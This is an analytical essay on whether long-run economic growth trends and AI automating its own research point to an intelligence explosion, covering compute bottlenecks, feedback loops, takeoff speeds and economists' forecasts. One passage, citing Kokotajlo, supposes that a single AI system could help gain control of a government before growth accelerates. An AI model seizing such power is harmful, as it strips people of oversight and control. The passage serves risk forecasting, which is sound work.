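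If generation times fall towards zero quickly enough, even small gains per generation produce a true singularity. Generations that last a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on all fit into two years, so a system that gained just one point in each would pass every finite score within two years. Generations of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on don't shrink fast enough, because their total length has no limit. If generations have a minimum length, larger gains in each one can't produce a singularity.

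Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A new method of making chips can take decades, and a better way of training a model takes months. AI systems can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but such changes can probably improve the system only so far if the model itself stays the same.

The path Ord considers most plausible begins with exponential growth at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, generation times fall and the growth rate rises. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth is exponential again, but much faster, until AI approaches some limit on its abilities.

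For example, suppose that each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last, that people need a year to build the first, and that AI then makes each round a fifth shorter than the one before. The first eleven rounds take about four and a half years, and the twelfth takes about a month. If rounds kept getting shorter at this rate, infinitely many would fit into five years. If no round can take less than a month, capability doubles every month from then on, which is exponential growth at twelve times the original rate.

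A takeoff driven by AI research looks more like one of Hanson's changes of growth mode than a single smooth hyperbola. But Hanson estimated the size of the next jump from earlier jumps, whereas here it depends on how far AI can shorten a round of research, which the history of farming and industry does not determine.

This path is also consistent with the one-cause view. The old ideas loop had a minimum generation time too, because a new researcher took about twenty years to grow up. AI could lower that minimum and leave the loop intact. Growth would then jump to a faster pace because the same loop could run faster, even though the path no longer resembled the old curve.

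These possibilities would be hard to tell apart while they were happening. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, it would outpace every exponential but never reach infinity. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless someone already knows the form of the equation.

### Experiments and other bottlenecks

AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. Whether a shortage of it would stop the software loop depends on how well better thinking can replace more experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing power by choosing and designing their experiments more carefully, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. If σ is below 1, extra researchers become less and less useful, and total research effort levels off.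 Progress could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced, in which case even a fixed number of human researchers would produce an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff in those years, and the companies used more of it per employee. From the size of that response, Whitfill and Wu estimated a σ of 2.58, which would allow an explosion. When they allowed for the possibility that larger models may also need larger experiments, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, so they interpret it as roughly zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

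The two results differ because of one assumption about experiments, and the data are too poor to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. A different ratio would not change σ if it had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

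Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they pay off. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

T is the computing power used for training, and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 has no effect until T also rises. In that case, software progress that seemed self-sustaining would have depended on a growing supply of chips. The real relationship is less extreme, but some methods bring much larger gains in large models than in small ones.

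AI may also speed up only some parts of research. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI improves only one of them. Even if that one becomes free, total efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, and less with finding entirely new designs.

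Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives another reason to doubt that past growth rates can predict an explosion. Companies now employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers. These researchers could work in parallel on many problems, but not on steps that depend on one another. The equation may therefore fail when labour increases this much, since economists have mostly tested it on growth of a few percent a year.

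### Software alone or the whole economy

A company could in principle run the software loop inside its existing data centres. Other loops would have to pass through chip factories and the rest of the economy. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought, compare three of them:

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone would accelerate |
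|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training methods | About 3 months to train a leading model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways to make them | Many months to produce a new stock of chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | Uses robots to build factories and make more chips | Years to build a factory | About 80% |

Adding the chip technology loop to the software loop raises the estimated chance of acceleration to about 75%, and adding chip production raises it to about 90%. These estimates are judgments that leave out regulation and conflict, but their order makes sense. If twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots, any improvement in the robots makes growth accelerate. Chip production is therefore the loop most likely to accelerate eventually, even though it is the slowest.

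The loop through factories closely resembles the historical one. Output would fund machines that do people's work, and those machines would produce more output and more ideas. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's review of the arguments, uses the same family of growth models for the past and the future. These models explain pre-industrial poverty and recent steady growth relatively well, and they generally predict explosive growth once output can fund more labour.

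The software loop shares only part of this mechanism. More minds still find more ideas, but those ideas don't have to increase the production of anything except AI research. In the farming economy, an invention led to more inventors only after it had fed more people. A more efficient AI program lets more AI researchers run on the same chips, whether or not anyone outside the company uses it. If AI progress exploded in this way, the ideas loop could partly explain why, but long-run growth in world output would be a poor guide to how fast AI would progress.

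AI companies already depend on a wider loop, because revenue and investment pay for their chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that most of this spending is financed by investors' expectations. AI companies can therefore buy chips years before the resulting systems earn enough to pay for them, whereas a farming society could not feed extra children on the food those children would later grow. This lets the companies' inputs grow much faster than the economy for a while, but not forever, so the software loop may eventually need the rest of the economy to speed up as well.

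*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of loop. In its model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research in every sector. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Neither loop has to be strong enough to cause an explosion by itself, so an r slightly below 1 for software would not rule one out.

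Slow sectors could still hold back the economy. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who laid the foundations for this kind of model in 2017, pointed out that growth may depend on tasks that are essential but hard to improve. Davidson's cheese sandwich illustrates the same problem. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation spreads fast enough. The disagreement is then about how fast machines can take over the remaining tasks, which a model of research can't determine.

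Trammell and Korinek, in a review of the economics of full automation, argue that automating production matters more for growth than automating research. If machines could do all the work of producing goods, including more machines, growth would rise dramatically even without automated research. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it alone. Their conclusion implies that a boom in AI software is a less reliable sign of an economic boom than robots that can build more robots.

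### Is a new driver already at work?

AI systems now do a substantial part of AI research. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by Chan and colleagues, AI did 1% of research and development work in March 2026 while people supervised it only at a high level. By August that share had reached 26%. The equation with L = C × A assumes a share of 100%, so it does not yet describe current AI research.

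Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much AI would have to boost research for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many tests. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. If r is 1, a gain of 4.5 points would have to double research effort, which means raising it by roughly 15% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive after the company's models had gained about 16 points. That is 9% per point, which is below the required 15% even though the fourfold figure is probably too high.

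On these numbers, AI research has not reached the threshold. But if r were 1.9, the top of the range Chan and colleagues use, the threshold would fall to about 8% per point, and AI research might already meet it. The 9% is also an average since February 2025, and newer models probably add more per point than older ones.

Progress in AI has also sped up on several measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted various curves to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four, but attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. A new technique can speed up progress without any feedback from AI to AI research.

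OpenAI, at least, now uses far more AI labour in its research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. But this figure measures an input to research rather than the resulting progress.

The smooth software loop could not easily explain a sudden jump in the pace of progress. With an exponent of 0.39, growth becomes seven times as fast only after about seven doublings of A, which would take 16 months if the first doubling took 4.5 months. If the pace rose that much within a few months, the most likely reason would be a rise in the constant s, either because AI had suddenly added a great deal of labour or because researchers had found a much better method. That would resemble the start of a new growth mode more than steady movement along a hyperbola.

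AI may therefore have begun to speed up its own development, but better techniques could explain the faster progress too. If AI labour is a new driver, its effect has so far stayed within AI research, since growth in world output has not risen. To test whether the feedback sustains itself, researchers would need to hold staff and computing power constant and see whether progress keeps accelerating. AI companies are unlikely to run that experiment, so Cunningham and colleagues instead ask them to publish how much they spend on staff, experiments and AI labour, and how much of the technical progress comes from AI.

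## What each view implies for forecasts

Martin's remark about the trend line was part of a broader argument that the next hundred years will probably be very strange. Martin drew on three kinds of evidence. The first concerns AGI itself, such as reasons to think that its abilities could grow very quickly. The second is growth trends that lead to an explosion when extended. The third combines the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that nobody has found other civilisations in such a large and old universe, with anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that we exist as observers at this particular time. Martin took this third kind to suggest that humanity is probably alone and lives at an extremely unusual moment. Martin thought the three together supported a strange century more strongly than any of them supported a specific claim about AI takeoff.

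The arguments for a fast AGI takeoff and for long-run growth acceleration support a forecast more strongly together to the extent that they are independent. If both rest on the same evidence, the forecast should count that evidence only once, even if the two arguments present it differently.

### When evidence counts twice

The Fermi and anthropic arguments are the most clearly separate from the other arguments, because they use neither economic data nor facts about AI. But they support any kind of unusual century equally well, including one in which an engineered disease ends civilisation, so they add little to a forecast of AI takeoff in particular.

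Whether growth trends add much to the arguments about AGI depends on what caused the growth. If the one-cause view is right, past growth is a test of the same feedback loop that AI would restart. If the separate-causes view is right, past growth gives only a base rate, showing that growth has sped up before and could do so again. The one-pattern view falls in between, because a regularity in past changes would be evidence that another is coming, but not that AI will cause it.

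Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance of an AI takeoff this century, or odds of 1 to 4. If an argument about AI then favours takeoff by 3 to 1, multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%.

| How the record relates to the AI argument | Factor for history | Odds | Chance of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both involve the same cause | 2 | 6 to 4 | 60% |
| The causes are separate | 1.2 | 3.6 to 4 | 47% |
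| The AI argument already relies on the record | 1 | 3 to 4 | 43% |

Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at over 10% by combining a chance of over 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a chance of over one in three that such AI then makes growth explode. The first number comes from sources unrelated to past growth, such as surveys of AI researchers and estimates of the brain's computing power. The second relies on growth models, some of which are credible partly because they fit the long-run record of growth. Raising Davidson's estimate because Roodman's trend line also leads to an explosion would therefore count part of that record twice. The overlap is partial because Davidson also used models that economists built to explain growth in the twentieth century.

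Assuming a shared cause also makes the AI forecast more sensitive to errors in the historical data. If the population figures turn out to be worthless, the forecaster at 60% has to drop 17 points to 43%, while the one at 47% drops only four. With these numbers, though, the argument about AI affects the forecast more than the historical record does under every view.

### Forecasting without naming a cause

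A forecaster can extrapolate from the record without choosing a view. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes an early version of this attitude. In 1983, Vernor Vinge argued that people could be surer that a technological singularity was coming than of the technical process behind it. He held that nobody could yet predict that process, but also that it was "not important".

Roodman defends extrapolation more cautiously. In the discussion below *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he cited the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who showed that people can forecast better if they also take an outside view, which ignores the details of the case. But he warned against taking the distinction between inside and outside views too seriously, since a hyperbola, a sum of exponentials and even the growth of bacteria could all count as outside views of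 the economy. He also gave significant weight to the possibility that all the great accelerations have already happened.

Still, he thought the hyperbola should affect forecasts even if people give it very little weight. His model implies that the expected value of future output is infinite, so giving it even a tiny weight alongside a conventional forecast of stagnation makes the combined expected value infinite too. This is correct, but the infinity comes from the part of the formula that nobody takes literally, and it is a poor guide to how likely an explosion is. If someone gives the model a weight of 1% and is otherwise sure of stagnation, the chance of an explosion is still only about 1%.

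Davidson has a simpler argument, which he calls the ignorance story. In Roodman's series, annual growth first passed 0.03% in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Each of the last two levels was far above any earlier rate, so a forecaster who ruled out unprecedented growth would have been wrong both times. Davidson concludes that 120 years of steady growth is too short a record to rule out another increase, at least for someone who doesn't know what drove the earlier ones. He would rely more on the recent steady trend for the near future and increasingly on the longer record for later dates.

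The same history is also evidence against expecting growth to speed up soon. Someone who predicted at the start of each century since 5000 BCE that growth was about to become ten times as fast would have been wrong almost every time. Ignorance is a reason to avoid both very high and very low probabilities.

When Christiano extrapolated from history to judge whether a takeoff was imminent, his answer was "maybe, maybe not". He added that even this was a big change from the common assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. It also led him to dismiss the argument that this can't be the most important century because most centuries aren't. For a more definite answer, he looked at what was happening in technology.

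Garfinkel, who doubts the long trend, reached a surprisingly similar position. He wrote that if growth has jumped twice, an outside view should put the probability of at least one more jump above 50%. The exact figure depends on the starting assumptions and would be lower than the figure from a hyperbola. It also covers a jump at any future time, so it can't serve as a forecast for this century without an added assumption about timing.

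Even an agnostic forecaster has to choose between counting years and counting doublings of output to estimate the chance of another jump by a given date. Two jumps in about 12,000 years is one every 6,000 years, which makes the chance of another within a century less than 2%. Christiano would instead count doublings. Output has doubled about 15.5 times since 10,000 BCE, or about eight times per jump. At 3% growth, output doubles more than four times in a century, which raises the chance of another jump in that time to about 42%.

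The two answers use the same two jumps but differ by a factor of 25. Either way of counting assumes something about what causes booms. Counting in doublings makes sense if a larger economy produces more of whatever starts a new boom, such as inventions, while counting in years makes sense if booms come from events unrelated to the economy's size.

A date for faster growth, even a well-founded one, would not by itself give a date for AGI. Roodman's extrapolation would give 2047 whether the growth came from AI, fusion power or something nobody has thought of. To derive a date for AGI, a forecaster must also assume that AGI will cause the growth and estimate how long AGI will take to affect output. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compares forecasting AGI from growth trends to predicting future fossil fuel use by extending the trend in global temperature.

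An accurate date can be weak evidence for the theory that produced it. In 1904, the historian Henry Adams turned the doubling rate of coal extraction into a general law of acceleration. He later predicted that technological progress would look like a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest, as Fisher and Severini recount. That date is close to the AI boom, but Adams knew nothing about computers, and his law would have seemed just as successful if the great technology of the 2020s had been nuclear fusion.

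### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

The views also differ on how abruptly growth could rise. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that before anybody builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse version that already makes the economy grow almost as fast. He calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff therefore requires growth to average about 19% a year for four years before it reaches 100%.

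On the historical curve, a four-year doubling of output would not be followed immediately by a one-year doubling. Each doubling on a hyperbola takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before it, so that jump would require B to be at least 2. Estimates of B for the long-run record, including Roodman's and Kremer's, are well below that.

With a B of 0.55 and 3% growth today, the four-year doubling would start in about 48 years and end more than five years before the one-year doubling began. Even a slow takeoff in the 2030s would therefore be a sharp break from the curve. For a slow takeoff in which output doubles during 2035, the four-year doubling must start by the beginning of 2031.

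A separate cause can produce either kind of takeoff. A reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* imagines that AI can fully replace human work, so that total output is simply AI output plus human output. If human output stays constant and AI output grows by a fixed multiple each year, the result depends on that multiple:

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output as a share of human output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of total output over the previous four years | Takeoff |
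|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 200% | 2.9-fold | Slow |
| 3-fold | 100% | 1.98-fold | Borderline |
| 5-fold | 33% | 1.3-fold | Fast |
| 10-fold | 12.5% | 1.1-fold | Fast |

In the last row, an economy that has grown by only an eighth in four years doubles in the next one.

The test is less useful if takeoff is slow, because that would not show that the cause was an old one. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the same four-to-one rule to the whole historical record, using estimates mostly from De Long. The Industrial Revolution counted as slow, even though many historians believe it had new causes. Only two periods broke the rule, and both findings depend on the least reliable figures in the series. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BCE, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and it probably also broke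 the rule between 10,000 and 4000 BCE.

A fast takeoff would be more informative about the shape of the growth curve, but it wouldn't settle the cause. It would rule out a smooth continuation of past growth, but the ideas loop could still be driving growth, sped up by AI systems that do research and can be copied in minutes. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* makes a related distinction between fast but continuous growth, which needs only a single hyperbolic process, and a discontinuity, which needs a switch to a new growth mode.

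### Decisive events before growth

Kokotajlo, the AI Impacts study's corresponding author, argues that forecasters should watch for the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, rather than watch output. More capable AI would cause both that point and faster growth, but perhaps through different capabilities and after different delays.

To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheap enough to replace millions of workers, and companies have to build factories and displace established competitors. But a single system that costs a million dollars a day might be enough to gain control of a government. A country could also keep its best AI for military use, so that it barely affected output. In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, useful inventions take several years to spread, and AI research speeds up dramatically in the meantime. Growth then rises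 from 3% to 300% without passing through 30%, although everyone has seen the change coming for years.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and this was already hard to reverse. World output still seemed to be on its old trend, and growth only picked up strongly in the nineteenth century. The comparison is loose, as he admits, and one could find others that point the opposite way. He also doesn't claim that the point of no return must come before growth accelerates. But if he is right that the two can be years apart, even a correct account of long-run growth might not help predict the events that mattered most. A forecaster who held the one-cause view would need separate evidence about those events, as would anyone else.

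### What economists and AI experts expect

Few economists forecast anything like explosive growth. In an older survey that Davidson reviewed, experts expected world output per person to grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100, and all thought it at least 90% likely that average growth would stay below 5%. Davidson suspected that they might have answered differently if they had seen the longer record or been asked about advanced AI.

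*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer survey that did ask about AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 forecasters with an excellent record, and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast US growth both overall and in a "rapid" scenario, in which by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The table gives the median forecasts of annual growth over the five years up to each date.

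| Group | 2030 | 2050 | 2030, rapid scenario | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Top forecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The rapid scenario is close to the one in which Davidson gave explosive growth a more than one in three chance. A median forecast of 3.5% is compatible with this, since a one in three chance of 30% growth wouldn't move the median, but the upper end of the forecasts is too low. The typical economist saw only a 10% chance that growth would exceed 7% in the late 2040s, and the typical AI expert saw the same chance that it would exceed 9.3%, though some AI experts forecast growth well above 10%. The comparison isn't exact, because Davidson was considering the world economy and any date up to 2100, but the gap is too large for these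 differences to explain.

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. That figure may already be out of date, because AI has improved quickly since the survey closed in February. But Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about long-run growth came mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how soon it would arrive.

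This is the part of the forecast that depends most on the cause of past growth. Respondents who expected little change cited historical base rates, slow adoption, possible infrastructure bottlenecks and the economic effects of earlier general-purpose technologies. Electricity and computers did not make growth accelerate for long, and if AI is like them, 3.5% is a reasonable forecast. On the one-cause view, they are the wrong comparison because neither allowed an economy to turn its output into more workers. The better comparison would be the centuries before 1880, when output did lead to more people.

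The economists may still be right about bottlenecks, and the survey is limited because only about 3% of the 4,866 experts contacted completed it. Other published estimates are even further apart. Karger and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, and a model by Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year after AGI. They also cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who give explosive growth by 2100 roughly even odds if AI can broadly replace human labour.
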